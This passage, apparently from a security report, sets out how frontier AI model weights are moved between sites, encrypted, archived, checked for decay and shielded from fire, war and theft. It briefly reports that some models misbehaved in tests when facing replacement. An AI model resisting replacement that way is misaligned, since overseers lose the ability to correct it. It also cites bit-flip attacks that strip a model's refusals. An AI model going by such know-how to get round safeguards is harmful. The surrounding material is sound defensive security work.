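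Under the draft's rule, the sites would have to exchange drives. With daily exchanges and ten seconds per step, each site would complete 8,640 steps between exchanges. DiLoCo, a training method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, worked well on small models with about 500 steps between exchanges. It is unknown whether a frontier run could tolerate about 17 times as many.

Thiergart and colleagues give an example they call speculative: reinforcement learning with one exchange a day. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. It has to write out its attempts before each update, so this kind of training is better suited to slow exchanges. If a step takes ten minutes, there are only 144 steps in a day.

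But exchanging drives daily, with one sent in each direction, means 1,460 journeys over the two years of the example claim. If the developer allotted the claim's entire 1 percent chance of theft to these journeys, each could have only about a 0.0007 percent chance of leading to a theft. The drives would need nearly the same protection as the weights, because a thief with an old checkpoint could use the later updates on them to reconstruct a newer model.

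### A transfer procedure for the example model

Suppose, using invented figures, that the developer needs to load an archive copy from site A into a weight enclave at site B, six hours away by road. The developer's archive drives read and write at 200 MB per second, so reading or writing the whole file once takes just under three hours.

1. **Authorise.** Two approvers sign a request that names the copy, the reason, the route and the recipient. This stops an attacker who has taken over one account from ordering a delivery to their own address. The signed request is the evidence, and it opens a new entry in the register.
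2. **Encrypt.** A machine in the enclave at site A encrypts the weights with a new key for this journey only, and writes the result straight to the drive. Anyone who finds or steals the drive can't read it, and the machine's own disk never holds a readable copy. A second technician inspects both the drive and the machine's disk and records the result.
3. **Hash.** Staff read the encrypted file back, compute its hash, sign the hash and send it to site B over the network. This lets site B detect damage or a substituted file. The hash must not travel only with the drive, because a thief who swapped one could swap the other. The signed message is the evidence.
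4. **Seal.** Staff put the drive in a numbered tamper-evident bag inside a locked case, and photograph the seals. This makes it harder for someone to open the case unnoticed. The photographs and numbers go to site B.
5. **Send the key separately.** The key system at site A holds the journey key until site B reports that the right file has arrived. One robbery then can't yield both the drive and the key. The key system's log shows when it released the key and to which device.
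6. **Track.** Two couriers travel together and call a control room at set times, while a tracker records their position. This exposes detours and unplanned stops. Copying the whole drive would take nearly three hours, but a solid-state drive that reads 2 GB per second would take only 17 minutes, so even a short stop needs an explanation. The evidence is the position log and the record of calls.
7. **Receive.** The named recipient checks the couriers' identity and compares the seals with the photographs, and both sides sign. This prevents delivery to an impostor and fixes the moment when responsibility passes to site B.
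8. **Verify.** A machine outside the enclave reads the drive and recomputes the hash. A match is evidence that the file is the one that left site A. It isn't evidence that the drive is harmless, because an attacker may have altered the drive's built-in software, so the file enters the enclave through a data diode and the drive stays outside.
9. **Load.** After dual authorisation, the key system releases the key to approved machines in the enclave. They decrypt the file and compare the weights with the register's hash of the readable version. This prevents staff from opening the file on the wrong machine or loading the wrong model. The decryption log and the machines' attestation records are the evidence.
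10. **Erase or return.** Staff destroy the journey key and shred the drive, or send the drive back under the same procedure. Without this step, a forgotten copy could sit in a drawer for years. A witness signs the destruction record, which closes the drive's entry in the register.

The file passes through a drive or a data diode four times, so the whole transfer takes about 17 hours, equivalent to a link of about 260 Mbit/s. Copying and checking take 11 of those hours, so faster drives would shorten the transfer more than a faster truck would.

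Site A keeps its copy until site B has verified the new one, so if a seal is broken or the couriers miss a call, the developer can destroy the journey key and start again with a new drive. A company moving plutonium doesn't have this option. The people in charge should have written authority to abandon a shipment without asking anyone, because losing a day does far less harm than a leak.

### How couriers carry keys

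The journey key is only 256 bits long, so it would fit on a slip of paper. Governments and banks have a lot of experience moving small, valuable secrets like this.

The US military normally ships encryption machines and their keys in separate packages. Each key package has a serial number, and each person who takes charge of it signs a receipt. Two people must be present whenever someone handles the most sensitive keys. When a key expires, its holders destroy it in front of a witness and report the destruction.

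Payment companies split a key into components, each useless alone, and send them in separate tamper-evident packages. The card industry's security rules require different delivery channels, such as different courier companies. Sending the components with the same courier on different days is not enough, since one corrupt employee could handle both packages.

The developer could send key shares in the same way, but it may not need a person to carry the key. The hardware security module at site B can generate a linked public and private key. Site A encrypts the journey key with the public key and sends the result over the network, and only the module at site B can decrypt it.

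An attacker could still trick site A into using the attacker's public key instead of site B's. To prevent this, someone from site A can visit site B once, read the fingerprint of site B's key from the module and bring it back. The fingerprint doesn't need to be kept secret, but the case needs evidence that site A uses the same fingerprint the visitor read.

### What nuclear transport offers

Nuclear regulators base packaging requirements on how radioactive the contents are and on their physical form. WNTI (2020), a fact sheet from a nuclear transport industry institute, describes five main package types in the IAEA's transport regulations, SSR-6. For Type A packages, WNTI (2021) lists tests that simulate normal transport conditions. Type B packages must survive severe accidents, and the European Nuclear Society's *Transport of radioactive substances* describes the tests.

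| Hazard | Type A test | Type B test |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | 0.3 to 1.2 metres, depending on mass | 9 metres onto concrete reinforced with a steel plate |
| Puncture | A 6 kg bar dropped onto the package from 1 metre | The package dropped 1 metre onto a steel spike |
| Heat | No fire test | 800 °C for 30 minutes, after the drops |
| Water | A spray before each of the other tests | Submersion |
| Load | Stacking or compression | As for Type A |

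Type C packages, which carry highly radioactive material by air, undergo even harsher tests, including an hour-long fire and an impact at 90 metres per second.

A prescribed test works well for a drive. Staff can fill an identical drive with random data, pack it as they would for a real journey, spray it with water, drop it from 1.2 metres and recompute the hash. If the hash is unchanged, they have direct evidence that the packing protects the data.

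The Type B fire test is much less useful. Ordinary drives fail far below 800 °C, so the package would need heavy insulation to pass. That is worthwhile for nuclear material because a leak would harm people nearby, but a burnt drive harms nobody and site A still has the weights. The developer should therefore aim for roughly Type A toughness and, if it has only one copy, make a second before anything leaves the building.

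Grading shipments by contents and form also works for weights. The grade would depend on what the model could help someone do and whether the file is readable. If public models have overtaken a model in every dangerous ability, an encrypted copy of it could go by ordinary courier. An encrypted frontier model needs the full procedure, and readable frontier weights should not travel.

SSR-6 requires more government approval as the hazard rises. Most Type A designs need none. For Type B and Type C designs, the country of origin must issue a certificate that specifies the permitted contents and any special handling. A developer could use the same form for its transport cases, listing permitted contents such as "one encrypted drive, no keys".

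These packages protect against accidents, and the industry relies on a transport security plan to protect against theft. Heather Looney, who heads an IAEA nuclear security section, says that more than half of the thefts reported to the agency's incident database since 1995 happened during transport, according to Counter-IED Report's *New IAEA Publication on the Security of Nuclear and Other Radioactive Material*. The figure covers many kinds of radioactive material and is not a rate per journey, but it is still a reason not to treat a few hours on the road as a minor part of the case.

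The IAEA's *Security of Nuclear and Other Radioactive Material in Transport* (2024) divides the work into specifying, designing and assessing the protection. It covers escorts, communications, staff training, a transport control centre, and approval of the security plan by a government authority. Most of this would work for weights. The plan for the example journey would include the route, an alternative route, the times for calls, and who can stop the move. No government authority approves such plans for weights, so the developer would have to find another reviewer.

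People usually trust seals more than they should. Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos tested hundreds of them over many years and found that one practised person with simple tools could defeat most of them quickly. An intact seal is therefore weak evidence that nobody opened the case, though finding a broken one is still a good reason to stop the transfer. Staff should compare seals with photographs and keep unused ones locked up, because a thief who has a spare can open the case and reseal it without any skill.

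Each handover record in the chain of custody gives the time, the seal numbers, the condition of the case and two signatures. A complete chain shows who was responsible for the drive at every moment, but it can't show that nobody copied the file. The argument that the weights stayed secret therefore has to rest on the encryption and on keeping the key separate from the drive.

### Delivery to clouds and overseas data centres

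The full procedure is realistic for an archive copy that moves a few times a year. Serving a model to the public requires far more deliveries. In an invented example, a developer that serves customers from 20 data centres and releases a new version every month makes 240 deliveries a year. If each had a 0.1 percent chance of exposing the weights, the chance of at least one exposure in a year would be about 21 percent.

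Developers normally have to send weights to cloud providers over a network. The developer encrypts the weights on its own machines, uploads the encrypted file to the provider's storage, and releases the key only to machines that pass attestation. The provider's storage staff can then handle the file but can't read it. But a data centre that serves the model has to decrypt the weights, so it needs much stronger protection than one that only stores an encrypted backup.

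The blogger elsiejang1 argues in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip and data centre in use. This is true if a thief can choose where to attack. Adding a site in a country where the developer can't vet the staff, or where the government can order the host to hand over its machines, weakens the case for the whole model even if 20 other sites are excellent. Each site therefore needs its own evidence, and a reviewer should look at the worst one first.

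A developer can avoid many of these deliveries by sending questions and answers between sites instead of weights. A 500-token answer is about 2 KB, a billionth the size of the example model. Sending it across an ocean adds perhaps a fifth of a second, which few people would notice in an answer that takes ten seconds to write. The main obstacle is that some customers and governments want their data to stay in the country. A developer could meet that demand by running a less dangerous model locally and keeping its best model at a few well-protected sites.

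### Export law

Sending weights abroad can count as an export under US law, even to the developer's own staff. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, the first US rule to explicitly control model weights. It required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Published weights were exempt, and there were exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries and territories.

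A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The example model would have crossed the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens, assuming it uses all its parameters for every token.

Companies had to comply by 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It promised a replacement, but no new control on weights appears to have taken effect. Because the Bureau announced the withdrawal before formally repealing the rule, a developer's lawyers should check the current text of the regulations before a shipment.

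The general export regulations still apply. A developer can send most commercial software and technology to most countries without a licence, and this probably includes the weights of an ordinary commercial model, although the older categories were not written for weights. But it needs a licence to send any of these to an embargoed country or to a company on the government's Entity List. It also needs one if it knows the recipient will use them for weapons of mass destruction or for certain foreign military intelligence agencies.

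Under the regulations, sending unclassified technology or software abroad is not an export if it stays encrypted from sender to recipient, the encryption meets a recognised standard, and nobody intentionally stores it in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. If the recipient would need a licence for the readable file, the sender generally needs one before knowingly handing over the decryption key.

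For an overseas journey, the developer should therefore complete its legal checks before releasing the key in step 5, and keep the key system's log with its export records. The couriers should not be able to decrypt the drive, because a border officer may open the case and order them to. If an officer opens the case, the couriers report the broken seal, and the developer destroys the journey key and sends another drive.

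## Keeping protection sound as media, keys and ciphers age

The example transfer takes less than a day, but the archive copies have to stay secret and readable for at least two years. Even without an attack, they can fail in that time because stored bits fade, manufacturers drop the equipment and software needed to read them, mathematicians find weaknesses in the encryption, or the people who know how to open the archive change jobs. Each of these problems needs its own check, because a file can be intact and still be useless to a developer that can no longer decrypt it.

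### How long drives and tapes last

Solid-state drives use flash memory, which stores bits as electric charge that slowly leaks away. JESD218, a standard from the industry body JEDEC, requires a consumer drive that has used up its rated number of writes to keep its data for one year without power at 30 °C. The requirement for data-centre drives is only three months, at 40 °C. A drive written once and kept cool should last much longer, but the standard doesn't guarantee it. Flash is therefore better suited to moving weights between sites than to storing them without power for two years.

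A hard disk's moving parts usually fail before its magnetic bits fade. Backblaze, a cloud storage company that publishes its failure figures, loses between 1 and 2 percent of its disks a year. Those disks run constantly, so the rate is a poor guide to how long a disk will last in a vault. Makers of LTO tape, the most common archive tape, quote a life of about 30 years in cool, dry storage. They base this on accelerated tests, because no current tape is close to that old.

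Reading can also go wrong on a healthy drive. Many hard disks have a specified limit of one unrecoverable error per 10¹⁵ bits read. The example model has 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so for one full read:

1.6 × 10¹³ × 10⁻¹⁵ = 0.016 expected errors

That is about one error in every 60 reads. If staff read all three archive copies every month to check their hashes, they will make 72 full reads over the two years and should expect about one error.

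Real drives don't follow the specification closely. Schroeder, Lagisetty and Merchant (2016) studied flash drives in Google's data centres and found that between 20 and 63 percent, depending on the drive model, had at least one uncorrectable error in their first four years. Drives that were read more did not have more errors, which undermines the multiplication above. Disks can also return wrong data without reporting an error. Bairavasundaram and colleagues (2008) followed 1.5 million disks for 41 months and found more than 400,000 blocks whose contents no longer matched their checksums.

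### What a few wrong bits do to a model

Many large models store each parameter in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the scale of the number) and seven for the digits. If a parameter is 0.01, flipping its last digit bit changes it by less than 1 percent, but flipping its top exponent bit multiplies it by 2¹²⁸, to about 3 × 10³⁶. A number that large will usually swamp everything else the model calculates.

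Encryption can make the damage worse. In XTS, a common method for encrypting drives, one wrong bit in the stored file scrambles a 16-byte block when the computer decrypts it. That block holds eight parameters, which become effectively random, and there is about a 99 percent chance that at least one of them exceeds a million in magnitude.

Accidental damage of this kind is easy to notice once someone runs the model. Damage that an attacker has chosen may not be. Three studies from 2024 give an idea of how few changes are enough:

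- Yu and colleagues, in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set a single parameter of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to zero, and the model could no longer write sensible text.
- Das and colleagues, in *AttentionBreaker*, flipped three bits in an 8-bit version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Its score on a standard knowledge test fell from 67 percent to zero.
- Coalson and colleagues, in *PrisonBreak*, removed models' refusals by flipping at most 25 bits, while the models otherwise kept working much as before.

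All three used models far smaller than the example, so the exact numbers may not carry over. The third result matters most for an archive because ordinary tests of a restored model's abilities would miss the change. Coalson and colleagues considered an attacker who disturbs the memory of a running server, but an intruder who can write to a readable stored file could make the same edits with much less effort.

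### Detecting and repairing damage

A single hash of the 2 TB file shows that something has changed but not where, so the developer can also divide the encrypted file into 2,000 blocks of 1 GB and list each block's hash in a manifest. Staff sign the manifest with a private key kept in a hardware security module. An intruder who alters a block can compute its new hash but can't sign the changed manifest.

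To repair a bad block, staff need either another copy or spare data calculated in advance. Reed–Solomon codes, which also protect CDs against scratches, produce this spare data using the same geometry as key shares. They treat the blocks as points on a curve, and enough points determine the rest. Adding 200 spare blocks to the file's 2,000 takes 10 percent more space and lets staff rebuild the file from any 2,000 of the 2,200. This repairs scattered damage but doesn't help if the whole drive fails. Staff can calculate the spare blocks from the encrypted file without decrypting the weights.

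The developer can use hashes to check that the bits are unchanged, but needs a test restore to confirm that it can still use them. Staff load a copy in a weight enclave, as they would after a transfer, then run a fixed set of prompts and compare the output with a record made when the model was new. Chips vary in how they round numbers, so the developer has to decide beforehand how far the output may differ from the record.

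Every test restore exposes the weights for a few hours. The earlier calculation of how much an attacker could send out of the enclave is based on staff opening an archive copy only twice a year, for 12 hours each time. If the developer uses one of those openings for a test and saves the other for a real need, it will test only two of its three copies before the claim expires. Between tests, staff can decrypt a small dummy file protected by the same master key, which checks the key, the approvals and the software without exposing the weights.

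### Equipment, software and memory

In the late 2000s, a team in California set out to recover the original images from NASA's Lunar Orbiter missions of 1966 and 1967. The tapes had survived, but drives that could play them were hard to find, and the team had to restore old machines that a former NASA employee had kept in her garage.

Tape drives go out of date faster than tapes wear out. LTO-10 drives, introduced in 2025, can't read tapes from any earlier generation. A tape that lasts 30 years may therefore need copying after ten, while drives that can read it are still easy to buy. Staff can copy the encrypted file to the new medium without decrypting it, but they must record each copy in the register and destroy each old tape.

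An archive should also hold the software needed to use the weights, including the code that defines the architecture, the tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) and the decryption program, along with the prompts and answers for the test restore. Code written for today's AI chips may not run on those sold in 15 years. A plain version of the model that runs on ordinary processors would be very slow, but engineers could use it to check a faster replacement.

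The loss of staff knowledge is harder to notice than the aging of media, keys or ciphers. For example, a custodian may remember that a certain cable has to be plugged in first but never write it down. The developer can find such gaps by having someone who has never opened the archive carry out the yearly restore from the written instructions, while an experienced custodian watches and takes notes.

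### Bulk ciphers and the keys to them

Two kinds of encryption protect the example weights. A bulk cipher such as AES-256 encrypts and decrypts the 2 TB file with the same secret key. Public-key methods such as RSA and elliptic curves let two parties who share no secret agree on one, and software often uses them to deliver the bulk cipher's key.

Quantum computers threaten public-key cryptography much more than they threaten AES-256. A large enough one could break RSA and elliptic curves with Shor's algorithm, published in 1994. The best known quantum attack on AES-256 would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is infeasible. An attacker would therefore target the message that delivered the AES key, if RSA or elliptic curves protected it, instead of attacking AES directly.

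An attacker can record encrypted traffic from a tapped cable now and decrypt it once a capable quantum computer exists, a strategy called "harvest now, decrypt later". The NSA warned in 2023 that this could be especially damaging for information that has to stay secret for a long time. Dangerous weights fit that description, and upgrading the encryption later won't protect recordings already made.

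### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, proposed a simple test of whether an organisation is replacing its encryption soon enough. It is safe only if:

secrecy period + migration time < time until the cipher breaks

The two periods on the left are added together because the organisation keeps sending secrets under the old method until its migration ends, and the last secret sent must then stay secret for its full required period.

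Suppose that in January 2027 the developer still uses elliptic curves to send the keys for its drives, that the weights must stay secret for five years after each transfer, and that an attacker will be able to break elliptic curves in six years. (These figures are invented.) US federal agencies must move their most important systems to new methods of exchanging keys by the end of 2030, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. If the developer followed this timetable, its migration would take four years. Adding the five years of secrecy gives nine, so it would fail the test by three years. If it finished by mid-2027, the total would be five and a half years, and it would pass by six months.

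Nobody knows how long the cipher will last, which is the right-hand side of the inequality. The secrecy period is also uncertain, since some models may stay dangerous indefinitely. The inequality is still useful because it includes migration time, which the developer can shorten even though it can't make the cipher last longer.

### The December 2026 warning

The NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency disclosed in a joint statement on 2 December 2026 that American AI companies had reported discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies assessed, in consultation with the companies, that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography", but they called for faster upgrades.

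The NSA's own release that day was more alarming. The agency called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat" and told the owners of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses public-key methods designed to resist quantum computers. It also said that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam, quoted in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, thinks the two statements address different questions. Encryption that is adequate for today's traffic can be inadequate for a recording that a spy will keep for ten years.

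Neither statement names an algorithm. Many people connected the warning with four papers Anthropic had published two days earlier on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. A US official said the warning concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. A panel of 21 independent cryptographers had already found that the attack in Anthropic's papers fell far short of breaking the standards, as MeriTalk reported.

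On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and, according to the companies, don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are keeping their methods secret and plan to finish migrating their systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

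Outsiders have had to guess the rest. Valsorda (*What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, 2026) compared the new advice with the NSA's standing recommendations and inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet's traffic, are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. He considers RSA and a larger curve possible stopgaps. Soghoian (*Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, 2026) reports that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one of the 256-bit curves was broken, though cryptographers may call a curve broken even if the attack is impractical. The government briefed Cloudflare, whose chief executive advised people to assume that RSA is affected too. The government's remedy is to replace public-key methods, which suggests that bulk ciphers such as AES-256 are not the problem, but no official has confirmed this.

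The episode also shows how quickly a timetable can go out of date. In October, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's approach to replacing the vulnerable methods. That approach deprecates RSA and elliptic curves after 2030, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026). Six weeks later NIST (2026) urged organisations to speed up the transition, and Soghoian reports that NIST is preparing an earlier schedule.

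### What the warning means for the example archive

The three archive copies at rest are fairly well protected. The hardware module uses its master key and a bulk cipher to encrypt each copy's data key, so breaking elliptic-curve cryptography would not help a thief decrypt a stolen archive drive.

Transport is more exposed, because site A encrypts the journey key with site B's public key and sends it to site B. If the public key uses an elliptic curve, a spy who recorded the message may one day recover the journey key. The spy would also need the encrypted file, which travelled by road. When a developer sends the weights over a network, the file and the message containing its key may pass along the same cable, so one recording could capture both.

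The developer can protect future transfers by combining elliptic-curve key exchange with ML-KEM, the post-quantum standard for exchanging keys, so that an attacker must break both. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports that browsers and cloud providers are already introducing such combinations. For the archive, a visitor from site A could also carry a stock of secret bulk-cipher keys to site B in a hardware module, which avoids public-key methods.

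Someone who learns to forge signatures in 2030 can fake a manifest from then on, but can't undo a check that staff made in 2027. So, unlike with encryption, the developer doesn't need to worry about recordings, but it does need to re-sign its manifests with a post-quantum method before the old one breaks. Signatures built into hardware are harder to replace. The NSA warns that it may be difficult to update the algorithms a device uses to check its own software, and that owners may have to buy new hardware. This could affect the hardware modules, the encryption devices on the links, and the AI chips whose built-in identity keys support attestation.

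A developer can act on such a warning only if it knows which methods protect its copies. The register should list the cipher, the method that protects the key and the signature method for every copy. It should also list encrypted copies that went missing, because a drive whose loss seemed harmless in 2027 could expose the model if its encryption fails in 2032. NIST uses the term "crypto agility" for the ability to replace algorithms while keeping systems secure and running. For an archive, this mostly means having the staff, spare drives and tested software to re-encrypt every copy within days.

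The discoveries also make weight theft more dangerous. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out that thieves might steal the new attacks from the AI companies. They might also steal a model that found one of the attacks and use it to find that attack again.

### How nuclear operators manage ageing

In the United States, a licence to store spent reactor fuel in dry casks lasts up to 40 years, and an operator that wants to renew it has to show how it will manage ageing during the next term. The work follows a cycle:

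1. Engineers list each part that matters for safety and every mechanism that could weaken it. The NRC's *Managing Aging Processes in Storage* (2019) covers many of these. One example is salty sea air, which can crack the welds of stainless-steel canisters.
2. For each mechanism, they either calculate that it can't do serious harm before the licence ends or set up inspections with limits for what is acceptable. An operator might send a camera into the narrow gap around a canister every five years.
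3. If an inspection finds damage beyond the limit, the operator repairs it, looks for the cause and checks similar parts.
4. Operators share their findings, and each periodically reviews whether its own programme still makes sense in light of everyone's results.

The industry also occasionally opens a cask to inspect it. In 1999 researchers in Idaho opened one that had held fuel for about 15 years and found no significant deterioration, and operators later cited this result when they applied to renew licences. The inspection resembles a test restore of a backup, except that one cask had to represent many others, whereas a developer can test every copy of its weights.

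This cycle transfers well to the example archive. The intervals in this table are illustrative.

| What ages | Routine check | Events that require action at once |
|---|---|---|
| Archive drives | Hash every month, replace after five years | A bad block, a fault reported in that type of drive, an overheated vault |
| Readers and software | Confirm every year that two working sets exist | The maker announces the end of support |
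| Restore procedure | Restore one copy every year, with a newcomer following the instructions | A change to the key system, the chips or the file format |
| Keys and hardware modules | Decrypt the dummy file and check the key shares every quarter | A failed test, a flaw found in the module |
| Ciphers and signatures | Review every method in use once a year | A published attack, an official warning, an earlier deadline |
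| People and contracts | Confirm names, deputies and vault contracts every quarter | A custodian resigns, the vault changes owner |

The right-hand column matters more for weights than for fuel because corrosion advances slowly enough for a five-year inspection to catch it, while a cipher with no known weakness can become useless in an afternoon. The December warning shows that the developer can't wait for a published attack. An official warning, even one that names no algorithm, should be enough to start the review and stop new transfers under any method that might be affected.

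Inspections create a security risk, because someone has to enter the vault and handle the drives. Software that checks the drives in place, on a machine with no outside connection, would make most of those visits unnecessary.

### Promises to keep retired models

Developers could limit these problems by deleting a model once nobody needed it. In November 2025 Anthropic gave up that option for many of its models. It promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on older models, users' attachment to particular ones, and the possibility that models have interests of their own. It also wanted to give models less reason to resist being replaced, because some of its models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. No other leading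 developer appears to have made such a broad promise.

Storage is cheap. A developer that retires four models a year the size of the example (an invented rate) and keeps three copies of each would have 120 copies after ten years. Checking every copy's hash monthly would take about 4,000 hours of reading a year, which one machine with several drives could handle. Keeping the copies secure is harder, because old models may remain dangerous and each has to survive several changes of medium, cipher and staff.

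A developer that promises to preserve a model's weights can keep three archive copies and still destroy the serving copies, the surplus backups and most of the checkpoints. To keep the model usable, the developer also needs the software and the test restores described above. A promise that lasts only as long as the company doesn't settle what happens to the drives if the company fails. The developer should name a successor custodian in advance, since a bankruptcy administrator might otherwise sell the drives with the company's other assets.

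### Disposing of a copy

Deleting a file usually removes only its entry in the drive's index. Overwriting the file works on hard disks but is unreliable on flash, because the drive writes the new data to different cells and may leave the old data intact. *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (Wei et al., 2011) found that no method of overwriting individual files was reliable. One drive reported a complete erasure when all its data was still there.

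If the copy is encrypted, the developer can destroy the key instead of shredding the drive, just as a tamper response destroys the key. This also makes any forgotten copies under the same key unreadable, which shredding one drive would not do. Each copy needs its own data key if the developer wants to erase one without losing the others. The method fails if someone kept the key, if the drive ever held unencrypted weights, or if an attacker later breaks the cipher.

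A developer retiring a copy of a frontier model should destroy both the key and the drive. The NSA requires government users to grind solid-state drives into particles of 2 millimetres or less, because a single surviving chip can hold a large part of the data.

Destroying the wrong key would be as permanent as a leak, so two people should approve any request to destroy a key, confirm that destruction would break no preservation promise or court order, and check that another copy has recently passed a test restore. A 30-day wait between approval and destruction would give others time to object. The witnessed destruction record should identify the key as well as the drive.

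## Covering accidents, attack and sabotage in one case

Ageing usually affects one part of an archive at a time, but a fire or an attack can disable drives, locks and alarms and incapacitate staff within the same hour. If the developer writes separate arguments for fire, flood, power loss, armed attack, theft and sabotage, each may be sound and the archive can still fail, because each one depends on everything outside its subject working normally.

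| Hazard | Argument on its own | How another event defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | Gas puts out any fire in the vault | An explosion has cracked the walls and the gas escapes |
| Flood | The vault is above the highest recorded flood | Firefighters pump water into the floor above |
| Power loss | Batteries keep the locks and alarms running | The batteries catch fire |
| Armed attack | Guards reach the vault within five minutes | The guards are busy with an evacuation |
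| Theft | Two custodians are present whenever the vault is open | A fire alarm sends both outside |
| Sabotage | Staff check every hash before loading a copy | After a disaster, staff skip the check to restore service sooner |

These combinations can happen by accident, but a thief can also arrange them, for example by setting off the fire alarm to empty the vault.

### The Daejeon fire

On the evening of 26 September 2025, lithium-ion batteries caught fire on the fifth floor of a data centre in Daejeon that ran 647 systems for the South Korean government. Around 170 people took nearly ten hours to put it out, according to Asia Business Daily's *Occurred While Power Was Being Cut Off for Battery Replacement*. The fire destroyed 384 battery packs and took down 96 systems, and the operators shut down hundreds more to protect them.

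The batteries were part of the centre's protection against power cuts, but keeping them in computer rooms created another hazard. The centre's managers had recognised this danger, according to Financial News' *BAI* (2026), and contractors' work to move the batteries to the basement is thought to have started the fire.

Concern for the equipment then slowed the firefighting. Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Restored* reports that firefighters used little water for fear of damaging the computers. It also reports that the gas system discharged but had little effect, because burning lithium batteries produce their own oxygen.

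Security rules had also weakened fire safety. State auditors found a year later that an official had refused a fire inspection because the server rooms were a security zone (The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026)). They put the damage at 351.1 billion won, about six times the centre's own estimate. It is uncertain whether an inspection would have prevented the fire. Asia Business Daily reported that, at a parliamentary hearing in October 2025, an MP told the fire service's acting head that the service's site reports left out lithium batteries.

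The fire weakened security elsewhere too. Three days later, people at a government building in Seoul, about 140 km away, could not use their mobile entry passes, according to a photo caption in Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025). The authorities also raised the cyber threat level (Red Hot Cyber's *A single data center on fire, an entire country in digital blackout* (2025)), which was sensible because attackers might exploit the confusion.

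Of the 96 systems, 95 had backups, according to Tom's Hardware's *South Korean government learns the importance of backups the hard way*. The exception, G-Drive, held 858 TB of officials' working files. But none of the 96 had a standby server ready to take over, so recovery was slow even for systems with backups. By 23 October, the operators had restored 450 of 709 disrupted services (w.media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025)). A developer with an intact archive copy could face the same delay if a fire destroyed the chips that run the model.

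### Drone strikes in the Gulf

In March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain with a drone that landed nearby. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) quotes AWS as saying that the strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and that firefighting caused water damage. *Amazon's cloud unit says drone strikes damaged UAE, Bahrain facilities* (Profit, 2026) reports that the impact at one UAE site started a fire, and that the power then had to be shut off. A single attack can therefore cause four of the six hazards in the table.

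AWS divides each region into at least three "availability zones", separate groups of data centres that can back each other up. The strikes seriously impaired two of the three UAE zones at once. The third kept running, but some of its services suffered because they depended on the other two (w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*). TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes this as an unprecedented loss that defeated standard recovery plans. The zones in a region are all within 100 km of each other, so a war can damage several at once even though a fire would not spread between them.

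AWS advised its customers to move to other regions. Following that advice with model weights would create a security problem, because staff would be copying them in a hurry to sites that the case has never assessed. RAND's measures for SL3 require several people, including a senior executive, to approve every new full copy, and those people may be hard to reach during a war. The developer should choose a fallback site, collect the security evidence for it, and name deputies for the approvers in advance.

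An attacker may also want to destroy the weights without stealing them. Thiergart and colleagues point out that states have strong incentives either to obtain models that can automate AI research or to stop their rivals from having them. The example claim's 0.1 percent limit on loss has to cover such sabotage as well as accidents.

### An event tree for an evacuation

An event tree starts with one event and follows what could happen next. Suppose a fire forces everyone out of the weight store at site A. The developer asks whether the guards keep a cordon and search everyone who leaves, whether the drives survive, and, if the drives survive and the cordon fails, whether someone takes a drive.

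The table multiplies the chances along each path, using invented figures. The drives survive 70 percent of fires, whether accidental or started by a thief. In an accidental fire, the cordon holds 90 percent of the time, and if it fails, someone takes a surviving drive 5 percent of the time. A thief who starts the fire picks a night with few guards, so the cordon holds only 50 percent of the time, and if it fails, the thief takes a surviving drive 90 percent of the time.

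| Cordon | Drives | Result | Accidental fire | Fire set by a thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Survive | Staff check the drives and resume | 63% | 35% |
| Holds | Burn | Site B supplies a new copy | 27% | 15% |
| Fails | Survive, none taken | Staff must look for tampering | 6.65% | 3.5% |
| Fails | Survive, one taken | A thief has an encrypted drive | 0.35% | 31.5% |
| Fails | Appear to have burned | Nobody can rule out a theft | 3% | 15% |

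A theft is 90 times more likely in the last column than in the column before it. Records of accidental fires are therefore a poor guide to arson, and the case needs separate figures for the two.

In the bottom row, a missing drive may have melted in the fire, but if the cordon failed, someone may have carried it out. In that case, the developer should treat the drive as stolen unless staff find its remains.

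Encryption still protects a stolen drive if the keys are safe. But if the hardware module that holds the master key is in the room next to the drives, an evacuation that leaves the drives unguarded leaves the module unguarded too. The module and the key shares should therefore be kept in other buildings.

### Fault trees and common causes

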